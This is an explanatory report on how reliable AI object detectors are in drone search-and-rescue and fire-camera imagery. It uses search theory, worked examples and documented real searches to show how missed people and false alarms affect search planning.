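# AI object detection in search-and-rescue and fire-monitoring imagery: how reliable it is, how reliable it must be, and how it is assured

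## What do these detectors do, and who uses them?

An object detector is a computer vision program that finds things of a given kind in an image and marks where they are. Rescue teams use detectors to look for missing people in drone pictures. Fire agencies use them to look for smoke in pictures from mountaintop cameras and for heat in satellite measurements. In all of these jobs, there are more images than people have time to examine, and delay can be fatal.

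Most current systems rely on a learned detector, a neural network trained on labelled images to mark where it finds a person, vehicle, smoke or fire. People first draw boxes around the targets in a large set of example images, but they don't write rules for what a person looks like from above. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its boxes are close to the ones people drew.

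For each image, the detector returns a list of findings, each with a location, a class (such as "person" or "smoke") and a score between 0 and 1. The location is usually a rectangular box. Some detectors instead return a mask, which marks individual pixels and suits smoke because a plume has no clear edge. Higher scores indicate stronger findings, but a score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that a person is there only if someone has checked, using images with known answers, that about 80% of findings with that score are correct.

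The user sees only the findings that score above a confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also raises more false alarms. In a test, researchers can try every threshold afterwards and report the one that gives the best results. On a mission, nobody yet knows which findings are correct, so the team uses a frozen threshold, which is chosen before use and left unchanged.

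### From the camera to a decision

*Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) describes the usual sequence of a drone search. Coordinators first spend about an hour dividing up the search area on a map and assigning teams. Drone pilots may then make a quick pass along roads, power lines, open fields and water, watching the live video for the missing person. If that fails, drones fly whole sectors in an automatic pattern with the camera pointing straight down. A wide survey like this can produce between 1,000 and 50,000 images, which trained team members check one at a time on a large monitor, a job rescuers call squinting. When they see something, a ground team gets the GPS position.

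A learned detector screens images before a person examines them. It can sort stored images so that reviewers open the marked ones first, or it can draw boxes on the pilot's live video. *ICAR 2025* (Hansen, Gjersvoll and Halvorsen, 2025), a presentation from the Norwegian Red Cross's drone group, lists four options: analysing the images after the flight, analysing them live over the network, using a computer in the field, or running software inside the drone's controller. A person then looks at the marked patch and decides whether to bring the drone lower, send a team, or move on.

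Many rescues involve no such step. In November 2025, two German tourists were stuck on a cliff on the Greek island of Skiathos. Control-centre staff examined the drone's colour and thermal images with specialised thermal software, worked out where the tourists were and shared the position with the other agencies, according to the Civil Protection Knowledge Network (2026), a European Union forum for disaster responders.

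A mountaintop camera stays in one place and typically turns through a fixed round of views, taking a picture at each, so it photographs the same hills every day. A learned detector checks every picture and alerts a dispatch centre when a suspected plume scores above the threshold. A dispatcher looks at the picture, often zooms in, and checks whether a second camera shows the same plume, because bearings from two cameras fix its position. The dispatcher then sends a crew, keeps watching or dismisses the alert. Fog, low cloud, dust and steam can look like smoke. ALERTCalifornia, run by the University of California San Diego, is a large network of this kind.

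Satellites detect fires mostly by measuring infrared radiation, chiefly at wavelengths around four micrometres, where burning material gives off far more than ordinary ground does. One pixel commonly covers an area several hundred metres to a few kilometres across, but a fire that fills a small fraction of that area can still raise the reading well above those of neighbouring pixels. Long-established programs use a fixed rule that flags a pixel if it differs enough from its surroundings. Newer learned detectors use patterns across many pixels or successive images. Both produce a map of suspect pixels, which an analyst can compare with known furnaces and gas flares before anyone calls a fire service. Cloud can hide a fire altogether. Satellites in low orbit pass over a given place only a few times a day, while those in geostationary orbit send an image every few minutes but with coarser pixels.

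### How to count hits and errors

Suppose a test set holds 100 drone frames, and four of them show one person each. The detector returns eight boxes. From highest to lowest score, they are on a person (0.95), a rock (0.90), a person (0.80), a shadow (0.60), a bush (0.55), a person (0.40), another rock (0.30) and a tree stump (0.20). It misses the fourth person.

Recall is the share of the targets present in the test images that the detector marks. Precision is the share of its marks that are real targets. The false alarm rate is the number of wrong marks per unit of work, here per frame. All of them depend on the threshold:

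| Confidence threshold | People marked | Wrong marks | Recall | Precision | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 0.01 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 50% | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 5 | 75% | 38% | 0.05 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.35 finds one more person but adds two false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.10 adds only false alarms. The fourth person is still a silent miss, meaning nothing on the screen shows that the detector missed anyone.

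Average precision summarizes the whole ranked list in one number. The simplest version takes the precision at each point in the list where a real person appears: 1 out of 1, then 2 out of 3, then 3 out of 6. The person without a box counts as zero, so the average over the four people is 0.54. Test sets differ in how they smooth this sum. The average over several classes is called mAP. Average precision is useful for comparing detectors, but a search team cannot tell from it how many people the detector will miss at the threshold the team uses.

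Precision also depends on how rare the targets are. On a real search, the same detector at 0.35 might process 10,000 frames, with the missing person again in only four. If the rates hold, it marks three of the four and raises 300 false alarms. Recall is still 75%, but precision drops from 50% to 1%. Precision measured on test sets in which most images contain somebody is therefore higher than it would be on a real search.

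Recall also depends on whether it is counted per frame or per person. If the four frames show one hiker as the drone passes overhead, marking the hiker in three of them gives 75% recall per frame but 100% per person, because one mark is enough if somebody follows it up. Fire camera results also depend on the unit, since a detector may miss a fire in the first ten pictures and mark it in the eleventh. False alarms from these cameras are usually best counted per camera per day.

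To be usable, an accuracy figure needs to come with a definition of a hit, a false-alarm rate and a description of the test. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) count a hit when the centre of the detector's box falls inside the labelled box, with a margin of 1.5 pixels on each side. They count a second mark on the same person as a duplicate, not a false alarm. By this measure, YOLO11n, a small standard detector with 2.6 million parameters, found 54.5% of the labelled people in a set of thermal drone images, with 0.14 false alarms per frame. Venkat and Anjali fixed the thresholds beforehand and tested on blocks of recordings kept out of training. They inferred those blocks from frame numbers, so the sites may not have been new to the detector.

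### Why people are hard to find from the air

A person seen from search height takes up very little of the picture. The Norwegian police fly their standard patterns at 100 m, as police superintendent Nilsen explains in *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations*. At that height, each pixel of a typical thermal camera, 640 pixels wide, covers about 9 cm of ground, so a person's shoulders span five or six pixels and an adult lying down measures 18 to 22 from head to foot. In *Requirements and Limitations of Thermal Drones for Effective Search and Rescue*, Burke, McWhirter and colleagues (2019) calculated that a wider lens at the same height gives four pixels for the shoulders and 15 for a person lying down. They put the minimum for telling a human from another warm object, such as an animal, at about ten pixels.

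Colour cameras record far more pixels, but much of that detail can be lost before detection because many networks take a small input image. Shrinking a 4K frame from 3,840 pixels wide to 640 reduces a person 30 pixels long to 5 pixels. Tiling avoids this loss by cutting the large image into pieces and running the detector on each, but it takes more computing time. Venkat and Anjali needed 24 tiles to cover one 4K frame.

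Most of the footage also shows no one. Burke and colleagues flew over volunteers who hid in water, long grass, rocks and woodland around Morecambe Bay in north-west England. Each flight of five to ten minutes yielded 5,400 to 14,400 frames, of which 150 to 1,500 showed a person. This was an exercise, and the volunteers were known to be in the area. In a real search, the person may appear in only a few frames or none, and each empty frame is another chance for a false alarm.

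Colour and thermal cameras fail in different conditions. A colour camera needs light and a person who stands out from the ground. Nilsen notes that shadows and weak contrast often make clothing less distinct than searchers expect. *AegisBench* (2026) examined three colour detector designs on HERIDAL and SARD, the two standard sets of rescue images, and reports that low light cut recall to zero for all three at every threshold.

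A thermal camera works in the dark and, according to Burke and colleagues, through some fog and mist, but not through falling rain or snow. It can only pick out a person whose temperature differs from the surroundings. Heavy clothing or a sleeping bag hides body heat, and a dead body cools until it matches its surroundings. On a cool night after a sunny day, rocks and trees give off stored heat and also show up as warm spots. A person underwater does not show up at all. The smaller the temperature difference, the lower the drone has to fly. In Burke and colleagues' simulations, a person 3 °C warmer than the ground faded into the background at less than a third of the height that a person 10 °C warmer did. The Norwegian police prefer thermal cameras for most searches because their climate usually provides enough contrast, and they use colour cameras to check what a warm spot is. Neither type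 of camera works well through a closed tree canopy.

### Older software that goes by the same name

Rescue teams used image software before learned detectors became practical, and much of it is still in use. Loc8 searches drone pictures for clusters of pixels in a colour the user picks, such as the orange of a missing climber's jacket (Scientific American, *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue*). Eagle Eyes does not require the user to choose a colour. Its creator told DroneXL (2025), a trade news site, that it mainly measures how well each pixel fits the range of colours in the image, and it highlights those that don't fit.

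The automatic method that Burke and colleagues tried in Morecambe Bay also used a simple rule, flagging the warmest 1% of pixels wherever they formed a patch of about the right size for a person. It found the volunteers everywhere except in the woods, but also flagged warm engines, roofs and rocks. The team would have preferred a learned detector but had too few flights to train one.

A colour or heat rule needs no training images, and anyone can explain why it flagged a patch. However, it ignores human shape, so a colour rule cannot distinguish a person in drab clothes from brown ground. A learned detector can use shape, but it may fail on poses, terrain or camera angles missing from its training images. Press reports tend to call both kinds "AI". Scientific American, for example, calls Loc8 artificially intelligent software, so a story about AI finding a hiker may not involve a learned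 detector.

### How much rescuers use drones, and detectors

Drones themselves are now routine in police and rescue work. British police flew them 26,584 times between October 2024 and March 2025, for all kinds of incidents, and located 649 missing people, as Superintendent Evans (2025) reports in *Drone technology improving officer and community safety*. Scottish mountain rescue has 33 trained drone pilots, according to Shimanski's *Air Rescue Commission Final Report* (2025). One volunteer team in Colorado told Scientific American that it uses drones on about 20% of its missions.

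Trong-Johansen and Huse (2026) write in *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*, an article in the engineering magazine *Teknisk Ukeblad*, that volunteers in Norway fly drones in almost all search and rescue operations, and that the Norwegian Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 drone searches in 2025. The second figure probably refers to all of the organisation's search and rescue missions that year, which its annual report, *Felles ansvar* (Haile and Meidell, 2026), puts at 1,456. Of these, 905 were pick-ups of people whose location rescuers already knew, and only 406 were searches on land for someone missing. The Red Cross therefore cannot have flown drones in more than 406 land searches, and the report gives no separate count for drones.

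These totals don't separate flights that used a learned detector from flights that people watched by eye, but people still appear to do most of the searching themselves. The Norwegian police found 63 people with drones in 2023 using a method that relied on a pilot scanning the screen. Murphy and Manzini knew of only three real wilderness or flood searches, up to 2023, that had used computer vision or machine learning. In late 2025, Hansen and colleagues still described Norway as "quite slow" on AI and contrasted it with Romania, which runs image analysis for the whole country on 17 servers.

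Newer equipment may change this even if no team sets out to adopt a detector. Drone News Africa (2026) reports that the drones Humberside Police in England introduced in 2026 have built-in AI to help locate missing people.

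## How does a missed person or a false alarm change a search?

A search coordinator rarely has enough people to look everywhere at once, so each detection result affects where they search next. If the detector misses a person, the area looks less promising and the coordinator sends teams elsewhere, while a false alarm, such as a rock marked as a person, takes someone's time to check. The harm from either error depends on what the coordinator does next, and search theory, a branch of applied mathematics, provides a way to calculate it.

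### The chance that a search succeeds

Search theory began in the US Navy during the Second World War, when the mathematician Bernard Koopman and others needed an efficient way to find submarines. The US Coast Guard brought it into rescue work in the 1950s, and maritime agencies worldwide still use it to plan searches. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003) recount this history in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a review for the Coast Guard. They found that land rescuers had adopted only parts of the theory.

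The probability of area, p, is the planners' estimate of the chance that the missing person is in a given part of the search area. The probability of detection, d, is the chance that one search of that part finds the person if they are there. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) multiplies the two to get the chance of success. If p is 0.40 and d is 0.50, one search of that part has a 20% chance of finding the person.

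Planners of land searches estimate p partly from records of past cases. Nilsen explains that Norwegian rescuers use a database of more than 50,000 incidents to draw rings around the person's last known position. In past cases involving the same category of person, such as children or hikers, 25% were found inside the inner ring and 75% inside the outer one. Planners then adjust for paths, cabins and whatever they know about the person.

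For d, Koopman introduced the sweep width, which measures how well a given searcher finds a given object in given conditions. A searcher who finds everything within 50 feet on either side and nothing beyond has a sweep width of 100 feet. Another who finds half of the objects in a strip 200 feet wide finds just as many per mile, and so has the same sweep width. Multiplying the sweep width by the distance travelled, and dividing by the size of the area, gives the coverage, C. When searchers follow irregular paths, Koopman's formula is

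d = 1 − e^(−C)

A coverage of 1 gives a probability of detection (d) of 63%, a coverage of 2 gives 86%, and a coverage of 3 gives 95%. Each extra hour spent searching the same place raises d by less than the hour before.

The Coast Guard spent more than 20 years measuring sweep widths at sea, but Cooper and colleagues found hardly any measurements for searches on land. Search managers there usually asked returning teams how many clues they would have found if there had been ten of varying size, and took the answer as d. That question has no single right answer, because a glove is harder to see than a person. Nilsen acknowledges that the Norwegian police also had no thorough measurements of d for their drone flight patterns across different terrain and thermal conditions.

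A learned detector's recall on a test can overstate d because it doesn't account for ground the camera misses or people hidden from view. Suppose the camera photographs 90% of an area, trees hide half of that ground, and the detector marks 90% of the people who are visible in the pictures. Recall is then 0.90, but d is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.41, even if reviewers never dismiss a correct mark.

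### What an empty search does to the map

Suppose p is 0.40 for a wooded valley. A drone flies over it, the detector marks nobody, and the coordinator believes that d is 0.85. In 100 such cases, the person would be in the valley 40 times, and the drone would find 34 of those people and miss six. In the other 60 cases the person would be somewhere else. That makes 66 empty flights, with the person in the valley in six of them, so p drops to 0.09. In general, an empty search changes p to

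p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The top line is the chance that the person is there and the search misses them. The bottom line is the chance that the search finds nobody, whether or not the person is there. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives.

Now suppose the true d was 0.10. The drone would find only four of the 40 people and miss 36. The person would be in the valley after 36 of the 96 empty flights, so p should have fallen only to 0.375. The valley would still be the best place to look, but the coordinator has moved the teams out of it.

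Some planners leave out the division. The U.S. Coast Guard guide lowers an area from 60% to 15% after an empty search with a d of 75%, whereas the full formula gives 27%. Both methods rank the areas in the same order, so the next team goes to the same place. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, teams search ground that holds 90% of the probability, with a d of 90%, and find nobody. The full formula then gives 47% for the searched ground and 53% for the unsearched ground. The undivided figures are 9% and 10%, and Cooper and colleagues argue that such a low total should make planners ask whether their whole account of where the person went is wrong.

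### Why an overstated probability of detection does the most harm

A weak detector need not hurt a search if the coordinator knows it is weak. Suppose the example has three more areas, each with a p of 0.20. The only ground team always searches the area where the coordinator thinks the person is most likely to be, and it has a 60% chance of finding the person each time it searches the right area. The table gives the total chance of having found the person, including the drone's 4% chance.

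| What happens before the ground search | After 1 ground search | After 3 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drone flight | 24% | 48% | 74% |
| Drone flies the valley; d is 0.10 and the coordinator knows it | 26% | 50% | 75% |
| Drone flies the valley; d is 0.10 but the coordinator believes 0.85 | 16% | 40% | 54% |

The flight helps a little if d is accurate, but if d is overstated, the flight is worse than none. The team then searches each of the other three areas twice before it enters the valley on its seventh search. If each search takes half a day, the first six take three days.

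The coordinator's error makes the odds that the person is in the valley six times too low. Those odds start at 40 to 60, and a flight that finds no one should multiply them by 1 − d, the chance of missing someone who is there. The coordinator multiplies by 0.15 instead of 0.90. When d is high, even a small overstatement matters, because a search with a d of 0.90 misses people ten times as often as one with a d of 0.99.

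Understating d wastes effort too, but in this example it reduces the chance of success much less. If the true d is 0.85 and the coordinator assumes 0.10, the team searches the valley again when it would do better to search elsewhere. After six ground searches the chance of success is 80%, compared with 84% if the coordinator had used the right figure. All these numbers are invented, and different ones would change the size of the gap, but the example suggests that a coordinator who is unsure of d should err towards a low estimate.

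An overstated d can also lead a coordinator to end a search too soon. The Coast Guard guide advises planners to consider the cumulative chance of success when they decide whether to continue. After three empty flights over the entire search area, a coordinator who believes d is 0.85 would calculate that chance as 99.7%. If the true d is 0.10, the chance is 27%, and that assumes each flight gives an independent chance of finding the person.

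The mathematics does not correct for a wrong d. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong (2026) compares planners' believed chance of success with their real one. The plan that looks best at every moment can be worse than another, because planners may be wrong about where the target is. Hong also proves that, under the standard plan, both chances approach 100% as the search continues, but a lost hiker may not survive a long search. The analysis also assumes that planners already know how well their sensor works, from physics or repeated testing, and few teams know that about a learned detector on unfamiliar ground.

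Coordinators can make the same mistake without calculating anything. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) reports on discussions with eight police officers from five departments in Virginia. The officers said commanders redraw zones and reassign teams as negative results come in, relying mostly on maps, a reference book and experience.

### A search that passed over its target

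The search for Air France flight 447 shows how finding nothing can mislead even careful analysts. The airliner crashed in the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. Searchers used underwater sensors to look for wreckage, so the figures do not carry over to drones, but the planning problem was the same. Two ships listened for the flight recorders' locator beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. Two sonar searches of the sea floor also failed. In 2010, the French accident investigators asked a team of search analysts to estimate where the wreck most likely was.

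Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they chose d for the beacon search. They calculated that the ships' sensors had at least a 90% chance of picking up a working beacon within 1,730 metres. They went no higher because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches. Records from earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, d was 0.92. If they were mounted so close together that both would survive or both would fail, d was 0.72. The analysts gave more weight to the second possibility and chose 0.77.

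The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators later recovered one of the beacons and found that it gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. Both beacons had probably failed in the crash, in which case the true d was close to zero.

Two precautions kept that area from being ruled out. Because d was 0.77 rather than 1, the area kept 23% of its former weight before rescaling. The analysts were also unsure that the beacons had worked, so they drew a second map assuming both had failed, and on that map the wreck's position fell in a high-probability area. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week of looking. Welsh (2014), in a published discussion of the paper, points out that they would not have found it if they had ruled the area out as already searched.

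Stone (2014) says in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that one combined calculation would have been better than two maps. It would have treated whether the beacons had failed and where the wreck lay as unknowns, so that the lack of a signal counted as evidence about both.

A coordinator can do the same with a learned detector. In the valley example, suppose there is an even chance that the detector has its advertised d of 0.85 and an even chance that it finds nobody in this kind of forest. An empty flight then lowers p from 0.40 to 0.28, rather than to the 0.09 that would follow if the detector were certain to work. It also lowers the chance that the detector works there from 50% to 40%.

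### Why flying again adds less than expected

When a first flight finds nobody, the natural response is to fly again. The Coast Guard guide combines searches by multiplying their chances of missing. If one search has a d of 0.6 and the next has a d of 0.7, the chance that both miss is 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12, so the cumulative d is 0.88. For n searches with the same d, the formula is

1 − (1 − d)^n

This is correct only if the searches are independent, like coin tosses, and repeated flights with one detector are not. A person under a spruce tree will probably still be there an hour later. If the network gave a low score to someone curled up in a grey jacket, it will probably do so again on a nearly identical picture.

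Suppose two thirds of missing people are in places where the detector has a 90% chance of marking them, and that it never marks the other third. On average, d is 0.60 for one flight. The formula gives a 0.94 chance of detection over three flights, but the true figure is 0.67, and extra flights cannot raise it further. If p was 0.40 at the start and all three flights find nothing, a coordinator who trusts the formula will put p at 0.04 when it should be 0.18.

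Stone and colleagues allowed for this when they assessed the first six days of the Air France search, in which aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris and found none. They first worked out q, the chance that every pass would miss the debris if each were an independent attempt. But such a long run of failures seemed unlikely to be chance. They therefore assumed a 70% probability that something unknown had made the whole effort useless, and set the chance of missing at

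0.7 + 0.3q

However small q became, the chance of missing could never fall below 70%.

A repeat flight helps more if it differs from the first. The Norwegian police fly over the same ground in different directions, because a tree or boulder that hides someone from one side may not hide them from another. Nilsen recommends one or two passes over fairly open ground and two to four where vegetation is medium to dense. Returning with another type of camera, or at another time of day, can help for the same reason. A different detector helps only if it finds people the first one misses.

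Under Koopman's formula, several light searches of an area give the same final d as one thorough search with the same total effort. If the searcher is better than the formula assumes, the light searches give a lower d. Cooper and colleagues found that land-search manuals almost all preferred several light searches. They call this preference mistaken and trace it partly to a misreading of experiments from the 1970s.

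The experiments had supported covering the whole area quickly. In an example that Cooper and colleagues rework, 15 searchers have three hours to cover a rectangle. If they walk in one tight line, they cover a third of it in the first hour and have a 32% chance of success by then. If they walk in three looser lines, they cover all of it in the first hour and have a 63% chance. Both plans reach 95% after three hours. A fast drone flight with a mediocre detector can be a good first search for the same reason, as long as the coordinator records a low d for it.

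### What false alarms cost

The Coast Guard guide distinguishes detecting an object from recognising it as what the searchers are looking for. It notes that recognition in rescue work often requires someone to look at each detected object. With a learned detector, these checks can take up much of the available time.

The drone search for the missing hiker Patricia Wu-Murad involved 18,759 images. A detector that raised 0.64 false alarms per image, a rate recorded in a test of fast detectors, would produce about 12,000 false alarms across that set. At five seconds each, checking them would take one person about 17 hours, or a team of four a little over four hours, without breaks. The image count and the false-alarm rate come from different systems, so this estimate shows only the scale of the problem.

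The review averages 3.2 seconds per frame across all the images. Examining a whole high-resolution picture by eye would usually take longer, so even this detector might save time. But it saves time only if reviewers skip the frames without marks, so nobody would see a missed person in a frame where the detector marked nothing. Raising the confidence threshold until false alarms fall to 0.05 per frame would cut the review to about 940 marks and 78 minutes, but the detector would miss more people.

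If reviewers cannot rule out 1% of the 12,000 marks from the pictures alone, 120 places need a closer look. The Norwegian police pattern for a close search around one point takes three to four minutes, so checking them all would take six to eight hours of flying, plus travel and battery changes. If 12 places still look promising and a ground team needs two hours to reach each one and return, those visits would take the team another 24 hours.

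While a team walks to a false alarm, it cannot search elsewhere. Officers told Zhou and colleagues that short staffing already limited how many places they could search at once and made gaps and delays more likely.

Search theory can help choose which marks to check. Cooper and colleagues define the probable success rate as how fast a search raises the chance of finding the person. Suppose a ground team needs four hours to search an area that has a 20% chance of containing the person, and would have a 60% chance of finding them if they were there. The search adds 12 percentage points to the chance of success, or 3 per hour. Leaving for two hours to check a mark with a 1% chance of being the person would add only half a point per hour, so the team should keep searching its area. A drone that can check the same mark in four minutes would add 15 points per hour, so it should check the mark instead.

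### Detector quality in a simulated search at sea

A simulation gives some idea of how much a better detector speeds up a search. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (Angelis and Boukas, August 2026) models a ship that launches a drone after somebody falls overboard. The software uses wind and current readings to predict where the person may have drifted, and updates the growing search area every second.

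Angelis and Boukas simulated a drone that flies at 20 metres per second, takes 30 frames per second and has a 30-minute battery. It starts 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes after the fall. They compared five flight patterns, each with three detectors, which had a 30%, 50% or 100% chance of finding a person in a frame. They ran each of the 15 combinations 69,120 times under different winds, currents, delays and flying heights. Each run contained 100 drifting people, and they measured success as the share the drone found before it had to return. The table shows the average share found and the flight time needed to find half of the people, for three of the five patterns.

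| Flight pattern | 30% chance per frame | 50% chance per frame | 100% chance per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 52%; 657 seconds | 59%; 631 seconds | 61%; 622 seconds |
| Spiral from the centre | 77%; 267 seconds | 83%; 239 seconds | 85%; 226 seconds |
| Guided by the probability map | 80%; 230 seconds | 82%; 207 seconds | 83%; 195 seconds |

With the 30% detector, switching from the zigzag to the guided pattern saved more than seven minutes. Replacing that detector with a perfect one then saved a further 36 seconds or so. Stronger wind reduced the share of people the drone found with the guided pattern, from 97% at 5 metres per second to 65% at 25 metres per second, averaged over the three detectors.

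Detector quality may matter more than the simulation suggests, because the simulation uses a fixed chance of success instead of images and a real detector. The description implies that the frames are independent. On that assumption, a detector with a 30% chance of finding a person in each frame has a 97% chance of finding them within ten frames, which the camera takes in a third of a second. But a real detector that misses a person in the water with only their head showing among waves may keep missing them in later frames.

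The simulation also has no false alarms, so the drone never stops to check a buoy or a breaking wave. A single 40-second stop would cancel the advantage of the perfect detector. Angelis and Boukas are also inconsistent about misses. They state in places that the detector has none, which cannot be true of a detector with a 30% chance per frame. They also say the success rate of more than 80% holds even when the drone starts 20 minutes late, but the 80% in the table is an average over all four delays.

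### How much a delay costs in lives

To estimate how many deaths a delay would cause, planners would need to know how the chance of survival falls with time. The Coast Guard guide says that it often falls rapidly but gives no figures. Angelis and Boukas cite cruise industry data in which 28.2% of the people who fell overboard between 2009 and 2019 survived. That figure does not separate people whom rescuers reached in ten minutes from those they reached after hours, so planners cannot use it to estimate how many more people would survive if rescuers saved 36 seconds.

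The harm done by false alarms depends on how quickly the missing person's chance of survival falls. Reviewing the 12,000 false alarms takes four people a little over four hours. If the chance of survival halved every hour, only about 6% of the original chance would remain after that time. If it halved once a day, 89% would remain. A false alarm rate that is tolerable in the search for a hiker with shelter and water could therefore be fatal for someone in a cold sea.

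## What have detectors found and missed in real searches?

Few real searches are documented in enough detail to compare with these calculations. The table lists five in which software examined drone images and the results were published. The software included learned detectors and simpler colour rules. A dash means the accounts described below give no figure.

| Search | Software | Images | Flagged for a person to check | Outcome |
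|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cergowa, Poland, 2021 | Learned detector | 782 | 81 hits | Man found alive |
| Nara, Japan, 2023 | Colour-anomaly rule | 18,759 | 5,234 images | Woman not found |
| Nara, Japan, 2023 | Learned detector, two versions | 18,759 | 1,522 images, then 1,377 | Woman not found |
| Glen Etive, Scotland, 2023 | Colour-anomaly rule | – | – | Body found |
| Monviso, Italy, 2025 | Colour and shape software | 2,600 | – | Body found |
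| Snowy Mountains, Australia, 2026 | Drone's "AI", type unstated | – | – | Two hikers found alive |

### The first reported rescue

On June 28, 2021, a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease left his house in the Polish village of Cergowa and did not return. He had suffered a stroke the day before. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* (Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, 2021) describes the search. Three of the paper's five authors work for SARUAV, the company that makes the detector.

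Rescuers set out just after midnight on foot and on quad bikes, with a dog. At about 3 a.m. they began flying a thermal camera along the tracks through the meadows while an analyst watched the video, but they did not find him. The police paused the search from 6 a.m. until noon. In the afternoon the drone team photographed the area in colour, with the camera pointing straight down, and ran SARUAV on the images from four flights.

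The software produced 81 hits from 782 images covering 90 hectares. It marked the missing man in all three photographs of him, so at most 78 of the hits were something else. Analysts checked the hits in 6 minutes 17 seconds, or just under five seconds per hit. Copying the files, running the detector and checking the results took just under 28 minutes for all four flights, and 5 minutes 48 seconds for the flight that had passed over the man.

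He nevertheless waited more than four hours to be rescued. The rescuers started the software at 13:50 and it processed the images from that flight, but the analyst stopped checking the hits and resumed only after 18:00. Heat and thunderstorms had halted the ground search at 16:20. The analyst confirmed the hit at 18:21, and rescuers reached the man nine minutes later. He needed only minor medical help. In an earlier study of missing Alzheimer's patients in Virginia, only 54% of those still missing after 24 hours survived, so the delay could have been fatal. Niedzielski and colleagues call the delay unnecessary and recommend checking hits immediately after each flight.

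The detector made a real contribution. According to the coordinates in the paper, the man was less than 300 metres from the point around which rescuers had planned the search, yet the ground teams had not found him. Niedzielski and colleagues estimate that ten teams of three would have needed at least two hours to search the area the drone photographed, but they accept that nobody can say how the search would have ended without the software.

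The conditions suited the detector. SARUAV's instructions call for daylight, open country and images in which each pixel covers no more than 2 cm of ground, or 3 cm at worst. Murphy and Manzini point out that the man was in the open and in a normal posture. In ten earlier test flights, the software had marked 67 of 70 people in at least one photograph, but the trees in the wooded test areas had no leaves. Niedzielski and colleagues do not report how many false alarms it raised in those tests.

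### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old from Connecticut, disappeared on April 10, 2023, while hiking alone on the Kumano Kodo trail in southern Nara Prefecture, Japan. The police searched for three days with 26 officers and helicopters, but decided against drones because of the dense tree canopy. Her family then hired private teams, whose drones recorded 128 photographs and 243 videos. Neither the Loc8 colour software nor people reviewing the images found any sign of her. On May 3, the family asked the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, where Murphy and Manzini work, to help.

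In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) describe taking two frames from each second of video, which together with the photographs gave 18,759 images. One of their methods was the RX spectral classifier, a colour-anomaly rule that works much like Eagle Eyes. Almost every image contains some unusual pixels, so they grouped these into clusters, dropped clusters of fewer than 209 pixels, and kept only images with one to four clusters. They looked at all 5,234 images that were left, 28% of the total, and passed none to the search teams.

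Manzini and Murphy also trained EfficientDet, a standard detector, on the HERIDAL rescue images. A version they trained in a hurry marked something in 1,522 images at a threshold of 0.5. After more training, it marked something in 1,377 images at a threshold of 0.6, about 7% of the total. An image can hold several marks, but there were probably far fewer to review than the 12,000 false alarms estimated earlier for a different detector. They sent four images from the two batches to the search teams, but none led to her.

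The detector routinely missed search team members who appeared in the pictures. It often marked bushes, rocks and branches as people, and occasionally the coloured fringes a lens produces near the edge of a photo. Manzini and Murphy don't count these errors, so nobody can calculate recall or precision for the search. After the search, they tested both versions on HERIDAL images set aside for testing, at a threshold of 0.5. The final version marked 84.0% of the labelled people, and 78.6% of its marks were correct. The hurried version marked 53.7% of the people.

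Wu-Murad was still missing when they published. In September 2024, a fisherman found her backpack and a shoe near a stream, on a different trail from the one her family believed she was hiking (CBS News, 2025, *Connecticut woman's remains found over 2 years after she went missing*). Japanese officials searched there and found nothing more. On April 27, 2025, a member of the original search team returned to the area, in the village of Totsukawa, and found human remains and more of her belongings (Northwest Asian Weekly, 2025, *Search for missing hiker ends as remains are identified in Japan*). A DNA test confirmed in May that the remains were hers.

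The drones may never have photographed the place where she lay, because she was on a different trail. Murphy and Manzini had already noted that the flights seemed to cover only a small part of the search area. If she was in none of the images, even a perfect detector would have missed her, and the anomaly method's empty result was correct. The coordinators' main error would then have been in the probability of area. The missed team members remain the clearest evidence that the detector itself was weak.

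Murphy and Manzini know of one other failed attempt, after floods on the Blanco River in Texas in 2015. Searchers used an earlier version of the same colour-anomaly method but did not find the missing people, who had probably been carried one to three miles downstream and lay tangled in debris and covered in mud.

### Finds made by colour

Colour software has done better on bare mountainsides. In September 2023, the hillwalker Charles Kelly went missing near Glen Etive in the Scottish Highlands. Rescuers found his rucksack but not him, and scaled back the search after ten days. On October 24, a drone group from the Lake District photographed the valley where the rucksack had been. In *Rescuers reveal how new drone technology helped find body*, the outdoor news site grough (2023) reports that ground teams had already searched the spot at least twice and passed within 50 metres of his body,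 that helicopters had flown over it, and that dogs had searched nearby.

The group's software looks for clusters of pixels in colours unusual for the landscape. O'Neill (2024), in *How drones support mountain search and rescue teams*, explains that the drone follows the slope and tilts its camera to face the ground, so that six to nine photographs cover each point and can reveal someone whom a boulder hides from one angle. Covering a square 500 metres on each side takes 15 to 20 minutes. The group had planned flights over 20 areas, and the software found an anomaly after the first. Nobody could tell from the image what it was, so the team sent a second drone, which confirmed that it was Kelly's body.

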